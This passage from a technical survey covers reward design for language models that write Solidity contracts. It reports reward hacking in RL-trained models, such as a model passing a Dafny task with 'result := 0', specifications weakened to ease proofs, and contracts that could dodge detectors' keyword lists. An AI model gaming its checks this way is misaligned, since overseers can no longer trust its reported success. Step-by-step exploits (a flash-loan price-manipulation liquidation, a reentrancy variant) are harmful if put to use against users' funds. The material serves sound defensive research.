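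*Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (Wahid, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) used mutation testing to grade properties that models wrote in Foundry for contracts from Solady, a library of heavily optimised Solidity code.

| Author of the properties | Average share of mutants caught |
| --- | --- |
| Solady's developers | 31.75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, in three steps | 25.99% |
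| GPT-4o, in three steps | 20.81% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, in three steps | 18.94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, in one step | 15.54% |

In the three-step version, the model explained the contract, listed its properties in English, and then wrote code. On one contract, LibBit, Gemini nearly equalled the developers, at 74.34% against 74.83%. All three models are now old, so newer ones may well do better. The developers' own result is more worrying, because more than two thirds of the planted changes got past the properties they wrote for widely used code.

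In both studies the model read the code before writing properties for it. That suits an audit, but it is risky in training because the second model may turn a candidate's mistakes into requirements. Trail of Bits warns of the same danger when an AI agent writes tests to catch mutants. The second model should therefore work from the prompt, without seeing any candidates. This is also much faster. PropertyGPT took about 12 minutes to write the properties for one project, so writing them once for each of the 1,200 prompts would take about 250 hours, while writing them for all 48,000 candidates would take about 9,900.

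The generator could also write its own specification. This is the riskiest arrangement, because training that rewards proofs also rewards writing specifications that are easy to prove. It can happen by accident with SMTChecker, which reads assertions from the contract's source. A reward script should insert its own assertions and give no credit for proving the ones the model wrote.

### What models learned from proof rewards

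No Solidity generator has been trained on proofs, so the closest evidence comes from Dafny, where researchers have trained models to write code for a fixed specification and to write specifications for existing code.

Tan (2026) did the former in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a description and a Dafny specification and had to write the code. It trained on 618 tasks with a variant of GRPO, generating eight candidates at a time. Code that verified earned 1, code that only compiled earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. The script also gave 0 if the model had changed the specification or used Dafny's commands for skipping a proof.

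On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at its best. Partial credit explains little of this, because an average of 0.581 is possible only if at least 53% of the programs verified. But when Tan read the outputs for five tasks, some of the success turned out to be what the thesis calls specification hacking. One task had a complicated description about packing cowbells, but its specification required only a result of at least zero. The model's whole program was:

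```
result := 0;
```

The script's protections couldn't stop this, because the model hadn't changed the specification or skipped a proof. In another task, the specification included a helper function that computed the area of a farm, and the model called it. Tan counts this as hacking too, but here the program gives the right answer, and the only problem is that the model learned nothing about how to compute the area. Tan doesn't report how common either kind was across all 265 tasks.

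Tan then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the answer it gave away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. In a new training run on these, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The lower rewards are consistent with hacking having inflated the earlier ones, but the new tasks were also harder and used a different answer format, so the two runs don't show how much of the original 0.581 was due to hacking. Letting the model read Dafny's error messages and try again, for up to four attempts, raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

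Yan and colleagues trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny code. They first rewarded specifications that compiled and that the code satisfied. The share of verified specifications rose, but the share at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling, because the models had learned to leave out any clause that was hard to prove.

The researchers then added a reward for specifications that match or exceed the reference. Such a specification must allow every input that the reference allows, and for those inputs its postcondition must imply the reference's. If the vault's reference requires that a withdrawal clears the entry and pays the user, a specification that only requires clearing the entry gets no extra reward, because it doesn't imply the payment. The new reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly reduced the number of proofs. On unfamiliar programs,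 the largest model then produced verified specifications 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning.

A reward like this is no more reliable than its reference specifications, and here another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote them. Human review doesn't guarantee correct references either. In the Verus study, Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of 762 reference specifications as suspicious and judged 36 of those probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 model-written specifications that had failed the comparison matched it.

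### Paying for what a specification excludes

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced the reference with tests. They ran each program to get correct outputs, then had a model suggest plausible wrong ones. A good specification should reject the wrong outputs. The reward has four parts:

R = 0.05 × readable + 0.15 × compiles + 0.30 × verified + 0.50 × (share of wrong outputs rejected)

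Each part counts only if the earlier ones succeed. A trivial specification, such as one whose postcondition is always true, gets 0 overall. The paper's main example is a function that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The example includes 14, 100 and 3 as wrong outputs for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 as a wrong output for an empty array.

| Specification | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | Reward |
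| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always true | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| For non-empty arrays, no element exceeds the result | Yes | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| The result is also one of the elements | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| An empty array also gives −1 | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| A serious attempt that Dafny can't prove | No | Not tested | 0.20 |

Without the special rule, the trivial specification would score 0.50, more than twice as much as the serious attempt. Early in training, when few of the model's proofs succeed, the reward would strongly favor writing only trivial specifications.

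The graded score also keeps rewarding improvement after a specification becomes stronger than its reference. In one case, the reference specification for a function that searches a list for a name rejected only 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A model trained with a reward like Re:Form's wrote a stronger specification and so earned full marks, but that specification still accepted three of the wrong outputs, while SpecRL's rejected all eight.

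After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model produced verified specifications for unfamiliar programs 10.4% of the time, about twice as often as before. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%, though some improvement was expected because the reward uses the same kind of test. An independent measure, the share of specifications that Dafny could prove at least as strong as the reference, rose from 2.9% to 5.9%, compared with 3.0% under the Re:Form-style reward. These relative gains are encouraging, but the absolute rates are still low.

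Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller model with parts of the reward removed. Without the tests, the share of wrong outputs rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the proof requirement, the share rose to 29.4%, but the model produced fewer verified specifications than before reinforcement learning. A specification can reject every wrong output by rejecting everything, so rewarding the tests is safe only when combined with a check that the correct program passes.

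Solidity would need a different kind of test, because a vault's behaviour depends on earlier calls and on other users. One could record a short history from a trusted vault in which Alice deposits 3 ether, withdraws it and ends with an empty ledger entry. One could then alter the outcome in three ways, so that she receives nothing, receives 4 ether, or still has 3 ether in the ledger. The rule `withdrawalClearsEntry` rejects only the last version, so the test would expose the rule's weakness without running a prover. Nobody has reported trying this, and testing for reentrancy would require histories that include callbacks.

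### Checking a task before training

A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose it requires the vault's ether to equal the ledger's total exactly. Forced ether can break this equality in any vault. If the prover accounts for forced ether, a contract can earn the reward only by exploiting a mistake in the prover.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for such tasks before a coding agent starts work. One agent turns the task's description into a formal specification without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests. A third connects the two, and the proof checker Lean then tries to confirm that no program could satisfy both. The researchers tried this on 349 ordinary software tasks whose tests they had changed to contradict the description. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside those of the same model acting as a judge:

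| Result | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the contradiction | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unchanged task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard proved a contradiction in 51.1% of the tasks. It found others by running the specification, without a complete proof, for a total of 72.8% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The proofs depend on accurate translations, and when the researchers checked 60 of the proven cases, they judged 52 of the translations faithful. They didn't use SpecGuard to filter training data, and it wouldn't have caught the cowbell task, where the specification was compatible with the description but too weak.

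A trainer can check for both problems by testing the specification on a few known contracts. The specification is impossible or too strict if the repaired vault fails it, and too weak if the vault that keeps the money passes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes a broader check, which is to fuzz the reward program before training to find wrong answers that it accepts. For Solidity, contracts the model has already written are a good source of such answers, since they contain the mistakes that training is most likely to amplify.

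## Which real attacks do these tools miss?

A tool can miss a bug even when nobody wrote the code to fool it. Researchers have run analysis tools on contracts that attackers exploited, and have compared the types of bugs the tools cover with the bugs human auditors found. Most of the financial losses in these studies came from types of bugs that the tools aren't designed to detect.

### From textbook bugs to real thefts

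In *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts*, Durieux and Abreu (2019) marked 115 known vulnerabilities in 69 short contracts, then ran nine tools on the contracts, including Slither and Mythril. Together the tools found 48 of the vulnerabilities (42%). Mythril found the most (27%), and no tool found any of the 31 cases of predictable random numbers. They also ran the tools on 47,518 deployed contracts, and 97% of them were flagged by at least one tool, but four or more tools rarely agreed on a vulnerability.

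In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2023), Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues tested Slither, Mythril and three other tools on 127 real attacks on decentralised finance (DeFi) contracts, which provide trading, lending and similar services. The time limit was one hour per contract. An attack was in scope if at least one tool had a detector for that type of vulnerability. It counted as detected only if a tool reported the vulnerability the attacker had used, and two researchers checked each such report.

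| | Attacks | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 127 | $2,332 million |
| In scope | 32 | $272 million |
| Detected by Slither | 11 | $150 million |
| Detected by Mythril | 1 | $25 million |
| Detected by any of the five tools | 11 | $150 million |

The tools detected 11 of the 13 reentrancy attacks in the sample and no other attacks. The most common causes of attacks were missing logic or checks (42 attacks) and manipulated prices (29 attacks). None of the five tools had a detector for either.

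Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, studied both real exploits and bugs that auditors had caught before any theft. They collected 516 bugs from 2021 and 2022, mostly from contests in which auditors compete to find faults, and kept the 385 that an ordinary user of the contract could exploit. They counted a bug as detectable if any of 37 published tools covered its type, as though the tools never made mistakes. Even by this generous count, 79.5% of the contest bugs and the same share of the real exploits were undetectable. They also ran Slither and an older tool, Oyente, and neither found any of the bugs they had classed as undetectable.

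| Type of undetectable bug | Audit contests (271 bugs) | Real exploits (35 bugs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulated price | 6% | 34% |
| Faulty accounting | 27% | 9% |
| Related records updated inconsistently | 18% | 11% |
| Duplicate or forged identities | 16% | 3% |
| Unguarded route to a restricted operation | 9% | 23% |
| Interference between unfinished processes | 8% | 6% |
| Specific to one project | 16% | 14% |

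Price manipulation bugs are hard for people to find too. Only one contestant reported the bug in 75% of price manipulation cases, compared with 54% for all bugs that tools can't detect. This may be why so many of them go unnoticed until someone exploits them.

Results from paid audits are similar. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) classified 246 findings from 23 audits by Trail of Bits. The auditors used Slither in 16 audits and Echidna in 13, but in their reports they explicitly credited a tool with only four findings, all from Slither. Tools may have contributed to other findings without being mentioned. Missing or wrong checks on inputs made up 36% of the findings, access control flaws 10% and reentrancy 2%.

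Nearly a third of the access-control findings involved rules that were too strict, so human programmers also write over-restricted contracts. Groce and colleagues found no relation between how many unit tests a project had and how many faults the auditors found. A generator's pass rate on ordinary unit tests may therefore be a poor measure of how secure its contracts are.

### A liquidation at a false price

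The following code is part of a lending contract. Borrowers deposit WETH, a token that stands for ether, and borrow USDC, a token worth about a dollar. If a debt exceeds 80% of the value of the deposit, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying the debt and taking the deposit. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, adapted from a contract by Deus Finance that lost $3.1 million.

```solidity
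// whole tokens, for simplicity
function liquidate(address user) external {
    uint256 owed = debt[user];        // USDC
    uint256 held = collateral[user];  // WETH
    require(price() * held * 80 / 100 < owed);
    debt[user] = 0;
    collateral[user] = 0;
    require(usdc.transferFrom(msg.sender, address(this), owed));
    require(weth.transfer(msg.sender, held));
}

function price() public view returns (uint256) {
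    return usdc.balanceOf(pool) / weth.balanceOf(pool);
}
```

The price comes from an exchange pool that holds both tokens. Traders swap one for the other at a rate that keeps the product of the pool's two balances constant, ignoring fees. Suppose the pool holds 100 WETH and 400,000 USDC, so the price is 4,000 USDC per WETH. Bob has deposited 100 WETH and owes 100,000 USDC, far below his limit of 320,000. Alice, the attacker, starts with 100 WETH and 100,000 USDC.

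1. Alice sells 100 WETH to the pool for 200,000 USDC. The pool now holds 200 WETH and 200,000 USDC, so the price is 1,000.
2. She liquidates Bob. His limit has dropped to 80,000, which is less than he owes. She pays 100,000 USDC and receives his 100 WETH.
3. She returns 200,000 USDC to the pool for 100 WETH, and the price is 4,000 again.

Alice ends with 200 WETH and no USDC, a gain of $300,000. She does this in one transaction, so no other trader can correct the price before she finishes. She doesn't need her own money, because a flash loan lets anyone borrow a large sum and repay it within the same transaction.

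The contract updates its records before it moves any tokens, so Slither's reentrancy rule doesn't apply. No calculation overflows and no transfer fails. The contract stays solvent, because it receives the full debt and gives up only the deposit it has just removed from its ledger. Bob bears the entire loss, so an invariant that compares the contract's assets with its ledger will never detect it.

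A detector could search for the calculation in `price`, which Zhang and colleagues call a common faulty pattern. But the same calculation is harmless if a website only displays the result, and an attacker can distort a price in many other ways. In February 2026, for example, an attacker exploited a token called XDK, whose code removed XDK from an exchange pool whenever someone sold some to the pool. *Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacker repeatedly sent XDK to the pool and recovered it through the pool's public functions. Each round left less XDK in the pool, until the attacker could sell XDK at a greatly inflated price, even though the pool's price formula was correct throughout.

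A property can rule out Alice's attack without describing how she does it: while the market price stays at 4,000, nobody can liquidate a borrower whose debt is below 80% of the deposit's value at that price. Bob's liquidation breaks this property. To test it, a fuzzing harness needs a working exchange pool, a trader, and a reference price that the trader can't change.

Whether the test works depends on how the harness is set up. Alice has to sell at least 79 WETH to push Bob over the limit. If the harness gives its traders only 50 WETH in total, the price can't fall below about 1,777, and the faulty contract will pass however long the fuzzer runs. A lending contract that never liquidates anyone will also pass, so the harness must check that liquidation works when a borrower really is over the limit.

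The usual remedy is to average the price over time, so that a price lasting for only part of a transaction doesn't affect the average. A fuzzer could lower the price, let a week pass, and wrongly reject a contract that uses the average. Real traders would have corrected the price well before then, so the harness should restore the pool before it advances the clock. SMTChecker would probably reject the contract too, since it assumes an outside contract can return any number.

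### Faults that depend on what the contract is for

A tool needs the correct formula to detect faulty accounting. Compound, a large lending service, lost over $80 million because of a mistake in an interest calculation. Zhang and colleagues report that nine audits and formal verification had missed the mistake.

Access rules have the same problem. A token's owner can give someone an allowance, the right to spend a certain number of the owner's tokens. Redacted Cartel's token contract was supposed to reduce the caller's allowance after a transfer. Instead, it set the caller's allowance to the recipient's allowance minus the amount sent. If Alice had let Bob spend 10 of her tokens, Eve could transfer 0 tokens from Alice to Bob and then be able to spend 10 of Alice's tokens as well. The mistake was one wrong variable name in an otherwise normal-looking line, and the person who reported it earned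 $560,000. Checking the simple property that a transfer never increases anyone's allowance would have caught it.

Tools perform poorly even on simpler access-control bugs. Abdelaziz and colleagues tested six of them on contracts that anyone could destroy, and none reached 60% on a measure that combines missed bugs with false alarms. *Penetrating the Hostile* (2025) describes three published access-control bugs that Slither and Mythril both missed. Two specialised tools found all three, but one relies on a contract's past transactions, which a newly generated contract doesn't have.

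Other faults appear only when contracts are combined. Forced ether does no harm to the vault, but Wu and colleagues describe an attack on MetaLend that depended on it. The attacker forced ether into a contract that issued a token called mETH, which raised the value of each mETH under the contract's own formula, and then used the overvalued mETH as security for a large loan. To judge the mETH contract, a tool would have to take into account that a lender relied on its exchange rate.

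### Detectors built for these attacks

Wu and colleagues collected 276 attacks from October 2020 to March 2026 that manipulated a price, a balance or a similar economic quantity. The attacks cost $524 million. They tested seven specialised detectors and left out Slither and Mythril, which have no checks for this kind of attack. For two of the seven, they had to rely on published results for a smaller set of attacks. The table shows the other five, with their false alarms on 441 reputable applications.

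| Detector | What it examines | Attacks found (of 276) | Sound applications flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmartCat | The attacker's contract | 139 | Not tested |
| GPTScan | Source code, using a language model | 134 | 54 of 403 |
| DeFiTainter | Bytecode | 96 | 7 of 441 |
| PMDetector | Source code, using a language model | 87 | 13 of 403 |
| DeFiRanger | The attack's transactions | 69 | 0 of 441 |

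The best of the five tools found 50.4% of the attacks, but it can't score a generated contract because nobody has written an attack on that contract yet. GPTScan is the best candidate for a reward. Its detection rate rises to 56% excluding the 36 attacks for which it had no source code. It also flagged 13% of the sound applications that it could analyse. GPTScan uses fixed lists of function names and keywords to choose which code to pass to the language model. It missed an attack on a token called WSM because the name of the function that fetched the price, `fetchPrice`, matched nothing on the lists. A generator could learn to avoid names that match the lists without changing what its code does. GPTScan ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might analyse the code better, but it would still receive only the functions that the lists select.

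The boundaries between types of attack are also uncertain. OWASP lists the GMX theft under reentrancy, while Wu and colleagues count it as an economic attack. Any estimate of the share of losses that tools could prevent depends partly on how attacks are classified.

### Fewer findings and the same losses

The figures from Chaliasos and colleagues show that a tool's count of findings may be a poor guide to losses. Besides the 11 vulnerabilities that attackers had used, Slither reported 402 other issues in the robbed contracts, such as ignored errors, outdated compilers and reliance on timestamps. Fixing only the 402 would have cut Slither's count by 97% without stopping any of the 127 attacks, whereas fixing only the 11 would have cut it by less than 3% and might have saved $150 million. Chaliasos and colleagues didn't check the 402 by hand, but they argue that most must be false alarms or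 unexploitable, because attackers stood to gain millions of dollars by exploiting them. *Why Smart Contracts Reported as Vulnerable Were Not Exploited* supports this, as it found that 75% of 4,364 flagged contracts were unexploitable.

A reward based on these tools can make the bugs they detect rarer and leave the rest as common as before. Suppose a model writes four versions of the lending contract, two with the manipulable price and two with an averaged one, and Slither gives all four the same report. Their rewards are equal, so training on them doesn't make the model more likely to write the safe versions.

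Rewarding low gas as well as few warnings would teach the model to write the contract that Alice can exploit. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often read the pool's balances directly because the exchange's protected price function uses more gas. If the rewards for the four versions differ only because of gas, and the contracts within each pair use the same amount, GRPO gives the two unsafe contracts an advantage of +1 and the two safe ones −1, however small the difference in gas.

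Rewarding better code cannot prevent every loss. Trail of Bits reports that stolen private keys, the secret codes that control accounts, were behind 43.8% of crypto hacks in 2024.

### Why the tools are still worth running

Samples of successful attacks understate how well the tools work. Many developers run Slither before they deploy a contract and fix what it finds, so those bugs never appear among the thefts. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own data, and it also applies to the audit contests. A language model's first draft hasn't been checked this way, so it may contain many more of the simple bugs that tools catch. Removing them takes about a second of computing per contract.

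Custom properties could catch much more. Groce and colleagues went through the 246 audit findings and estimated how many each method could have detected.

| Method | All findings (246) | Severe and easy to exploit (27) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static analysis | 65 (26%) | 9 (33%) |
| Fuzzing or symbolic execution with suitable properties | 91 (37%) | 17 (63%) |
| Either | About half | 21 (78%) |

A separate team made similar estimates for 393 findings by two other auditing firms. Checking properties could have caught 67% of the severe and easily exploited ones at one firm and 63% at the other. Groce and colleagues call their figures optimistic, and nobody ran the tools to confirm them. The estimates also assume that someone would have thought of the right property before the bug was known, which is much harder than thinking of it afterward.

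Chaliasos and colleagues likewise estimate that property-based tools might have prevented 47 of their 127 attacks, and those 47 cost $1.1 billion. They raise the estimate to 75 by adding the automatic tools, but they include attacks that those tools were designed to catch and missed. If we add only the 11 attacks the automatic tools detected, the total is at most 58. However, the 47 include only missing checks and logic errors, and a property like the one about Bob's loan could also catch some price manipulation.

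A trainer chooses the prompts and so can write one set of properties for all lending contracts and another for all tokens, whereas an auditor may have to work out what an unfamiliar project is meant to do. Zhang and colleagues think general tests could cover five of their seven types of undetectable bug. The other two types, faulty accounting and bugs specific to one project, make up about 40% of the cases and need properties written for each contract.

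### Bugs in contracts written by language models

*Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) examines 1,033 contracts that three models wrote from 34 prompts. The prompts imitated a junior developer's requests and didn't mention security. They were based on contracts with known vulnerabilities, so the tasks may be riskier than average. The paper counts a contract as vulnerable if Slither reported anything of low severity or worse. The findings per 1,000 lines below are calculated from the paper's totals.

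| Model | Contracts with a finding | Average length | Findings per 1,000 lines | High-severity findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 33 lines | 19.8 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 53.2% | 59 lines | 13.8 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 75% | 222 lines | 8.1 | 16 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest share of flagged contracts of the three models, but its contracts were nearly seven times as long as GPT-4.1's, and it had the fewest findings per line and the fewest high-severity findings. A reward that counts findings would favour GPT-4.1's short contracts, even if they are short because they leave out features. Do and colleagues didn't test what the contracts do, and they acknowledge that Slither can't detect market-based attacks such as Alice's. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may produce different results.

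*Vulnerability Assessment of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts in Ethereum*, an earlier study by Vella, Cinà and colleagues, tested GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder, an open coding model, on 250 prompts each. After the researchers corrected small errors by hand, 36% of GPT-4's contracts and 16% of DeepSeek-Coder's still didn't compile. Mythril, run for up to 20 minutes per contract, reported 194 vulnerabilities in the rest, of which 117 (60%) were reentrancy.

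Reentrancy accounted for only 2% of the findings in the Trail of Bits audits of human-written code. The auditors looked for every kind of fault, whereas Mythril checks for a fixed list that includes reentrancy and leaves out most business-logic faults. Mythril also raises many false alarms about reentrancy, as the test on repaired contracts showed. Comparing its results with the audits therefore does not show that models are 30 times as prone to reentrancy as human programmers.

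The SolAgent study compared models with people on the same files, but it measured security by Slither's count of findings. To find out whether models make different mistakes from people, researchers would have to give both the same tasks and have auditors review the working contracts without knowing who wrote them.

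## Can reproductions of past exploits serve as a held-out check?

Reproductions of past exploits, kept out of the reward, could show whether a generator writes safer contracts or has only learned to avoid its tools' warnings. A past exploit leaves less doubt than a tool's report because the attack worked, whereas a warning from Slither may be false and a clean report from Mythril may only mean that it ran out of time. The blockchain keeps a public record of the attack, so anyone can rerun it on a private copy of the chain to test whether a different contract would have survived. The difficulty is applying these exploits to newly generated contracts, since attackers wrote each attack for a particular contract.

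### How a reproduction works

A reproduction is a test that reruns an attack on a copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the attack. Foundry can create such a copy locally, called a fork, from a chosen block. The fork includes the victim's code and stored data, along with the exchange pools and lenders that the attacker used. The test makes the attacker's calls on the fork and measures the loss by comparing balances before and after.

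Ye and colleagues restored earlier states in a similar way, but they re-ran the original recorded transactions. That doesn't suit most attacks, because the recorded transaction often calls a contract that the attacker deployed with the victim's address hard-coded. A good reproduction starts from a new account and creates its own attack contract, so a tester can aim it at another contract.

Many existing reproductions fall short of this. *TxRay* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language model agents that writes tests that reproduce recent attacks. About 2% of its tests contained a real attacker's address, compared with about 27% of the volunteer-written tests for the same period. Roughly half of the system's tests still contained constants specific to the attack, such as a fixed amount to borrow, which may stop working when the contract changes.

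### Where the cases come from

The largest collection is DeFiHackLabs, which volunteers maintain. *DeFi Hacks Reproduce*, ecosyste.ms' copy of the collection's front page, lists 572 incidents up to May 2025, each with a date and a type of flaw. Starlog gives a later count of 687, and OWASP's *DeFi Hack Labs* dates the latest contribution to May 2026. Some incidents can't test a contract generator, such as the theft from the exchange Bybit, which is listed as a "phishing attack".

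Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from this collection to measure how well AI agents can attack contracts. They excluded incidents that involved stealing keys or tricking people, using votes from three language models and settling disagreements by hand. An attack counts as successful if the attacker gains at least 0.1 ether, or 0.1 BNB on Binance's blockchain. The threshold keeps an agent from passing with a tiny, harmless trading profit.

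*Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Web3-AEG, a set of at least 38 exploit reproductions that security experts wrote by hand, collected for REX, a system that has language models write attacks. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) compiles 22 very recent thefts, each from a single flaw in a contract with available code.

Most of EVMbench's cases come from audits rather than thefts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, mostly public contests. The original release had 120, and 24 of those were part of a full attack task. In another mode, an agent repairs the contract, and the repair passes if the project's original tests still succeed and the attack now fails. This is close to what is needed to check a generator.

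| Collection | Cases | Date of attack or audit | Starting state | How it checks success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeFiHackLabs | 687 | Up to 2026 | Fork | Differs between tests |
| SCONE-bench | 405 | 2020 to 2025 | Fork | Attacker gains at least 0.1 ether or BNB |
| Web3-AEG | At least 38 | 2021 to 2025 | Fork or local chain | Foundry test |
| EVMbench, attack tasks | 24 | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | Clean local chain | Share of the target funds taken |
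| Peng, Wu and Zhou's incidents | 22 | After mid-February 2026 | Fork, one block earlier | Attacker makes a net profit |

Thefts have an advantage over audit findings because the attack is known to work. According to *EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026), each task includes an answer key to show that it is solvable. But when OpenZeppelin (2026), the security firm behind the contract library, reviewed the newest cases, it judged at least four of the "high severity" vulnerabilities impossible to exploit. One is a supposed reentrancy bug in a function that pays out before it subtracts from the caller's balance, which is harmless for the same reason as the vault with the checked subtraction. The demonstration only read an outdated balance mid-call and did not complete a theft.

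REX's scoring has a related weakness. Xiao, Li and colleagues sometimes counted an attack as valid even though the test failed with an overflow or an unexpected revert, particularly for reentrancy. A held-out check must not count such failures as successful attacks, because the checked subtraction protects the vault by reverting. It should count an attack only if the attacker keeps the money.

### Rewriting the contract behind the same interface

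One way to run an old attack against new code is to have the model rewrite the vulnerable part of the contract but keep its interface (the names, arguments and return values of its public functions). Suppose the drainable vault held 3 ether from Alice and 1 from Bob when an attacker robbed it. In a single transaction, the attacker deposited 1 ether, withdrew it with one callback, and left with 2 ether.

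The model gets a description of what `withdrawAll` should do and the vault's source with that function's body removed. The test then puts the compiled result at the vault's address in the fork, where the deposits are still in place. The new code must declare its stored variables in the original order, because compiled code reads stored data by position. If the model declared a new stored variable ahead of `balances`, the vault would read Alice's balance of 3 ether from the wrong place.

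Finally, the test runs the attack. In a separate run from the same starting state, it also runs an ordinary withdrawal by Alice.

| New `withdrawAll` | Attacker's gain | Alice receives | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays, then sets the balance to zero | 1 ether | 3 ether | Fail |
| Pays, then subtracts with an underflow check | 0 | 3 ether | Pass |
| Updates the ledger, then pays | 0 | 3 ether | Pass |
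| Always reverts | 0 | Nothing | Fail |
| Has the original bug but a new name | 0 | Nothing | Fail |
| Sets the balance to zero, then pays that balance | −1 ether | Nothing | Fail |

Used alone, the attack test would pass five of the six. The renamed function is as exploitable as the original, but the old attack fails because it calls a name that no longer exists. The attack also fails if the new vault makes users request a withdrawal before they collect it, whether or not the second step is safe. Testing Alice's withdrawal as well catches all these cases, including the over-restricted vault. That test would also fail a sound vault with a two-step withdrawal, so the prompt has to state that the interface and the order of calls are fixed.

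*Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus, 2025) tested seven programs that repair contracts automatically, and one of them made the mistake shown in the table's last version when it fixed a reentrancy bug. In that version, Alice's call succeeds but she receives nothing, so the check has to compare amounts as well as whether calls succeed.

The closest published test of this approach used older, mostly small contracts on a local chain. The researchers wrote attacks by hand for 91 vulnerable contracts, along with ordinary transactions that had to keep working. One program that edits bytecode broke the ordinary transactions in 26 of the 91 contracts, and another broke them in 21.

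The study also shows why attacks are worth running after a tool has checked a contract. Elysium's detector found no remaining problem in any of the 52 contracts that it had correctly flagged and Elysium had then repaired. In the attack tests, however, only 29 of Elysium's 91 contracts both stopped the attack and kept working, and none of the 29 were among the 26 with reentrancy. The detector in another program, sGuard, cleared only 2 of 35 repaired contracts, but sGuard's repairs stopped 25 of the 26 reentrancy attacks.

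### Choosing the legitimate transactions

Alice's single withdrawal is one example from a larger set of transactions, which can be taken from the chain's history. The test can fork the chain a week before the theft and run that week's successful calls on the rewritten contract. Calls from after the theft are less useful, because many depend on money that is no longer there. The set must also exclude the attack and any earlier rehearsals or copies. Those calls succeeded too, so requiring the new contract to reproduce them would penalise it for fixing the bug.

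*SolBehave* (Delvecchio, Fantazzini and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of rewriting without attacks. Seven open-weight models rewrote the functions of 250 real contracts, ten times each. The study then replayed up to 1,000 past transactions per contract, which took about 20 seconds. For six of the seven models, between 13% and 31% of the contracts that compiled had at least one version that accepted a call the original rejected, or rejected a call the original accepted. A rewritten contract may therefore stop an attack simply because it is broken.

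Their work also suggests that testing on a fork is better than testing on an empty chain. They deployed each original contract on an empty local chain and replayed its first 200 transactions. Only 2,098 of 8,360 contracts reproduced at least 80% of them correctly, probably because many depend on other contracts or stored data that the empty chain lacks.

On average, the recorded transactions called only 56% of a contract's state-changing functions. Delvecchio and colleagues therefore had a language model work out which calls must come before others, and used that ordering to generate new sequences that the original contract accepted. With the best model's ordering, these sequences reached 311 functions that no recorded transaction had called, out of 1,759. Many were setup and administration functions for the owner. A rewritten vault that locked out its owner could pass a replay of a week's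 deposits and withdrawals, but the generated sequences might reveal the fault.

Both kinds of replay checked only whether calls succeeded or reverted, so the vault that pays Alice nothing would count as matching the original.

### Trying variants of the attack

A contract can also stop one attack and remain open to a slightly different one. Bobadilla and colleagues found this in contracts that generate random numbers from public data. The repairs passed all the automatic checks. They changed the formula, so the old attack no longer produced the right numbers, but an attacker could work out the new ones just as easily.

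The simplest variants use a new attacker address, a different deposit or more callbacks. They catch a vault that blocks the original thief by address, for instance. More useful variants call back into a different function. Suppose the vault also has a function `give`, with which users can move their ledger entry to someone else, and the model protects `withdrawAll` with a lock but still sets the balance to zero after the payment. The original attack fails because the lock rejects the second withdrawal. But `give` has no lock:

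1. The attacker deposits 1 ether and calls `withdrawAll`, which sends 1 ether.
2. During the payment, the attacker's contract calls `give` and moves its entry of 1 ether to an accomplice.
3. `withdrawAll` finishes and sets the attacker's entry to zero, which it already is.
4. The accomplice withdraws 1 ether.

Together they put in 1 ether and took out 2. A program can generate such variants by trying every public function in the callback, which takes little computation for a small contract. Some callbacks are harmless, so a variant should count against the new contract only if it fits the same type of flaw or directly steals the contract's funds.

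### Turning the attack into a property

The other approach works for contracts with any interface, because it keeps the attack's result and drops its steps. For the vault, the result to rule out is that an outsider ends with more than they put in. If *D* is all the ether that the attacker's accounts deposit and *W* is all the ether they receive, the property is

W ≤ D

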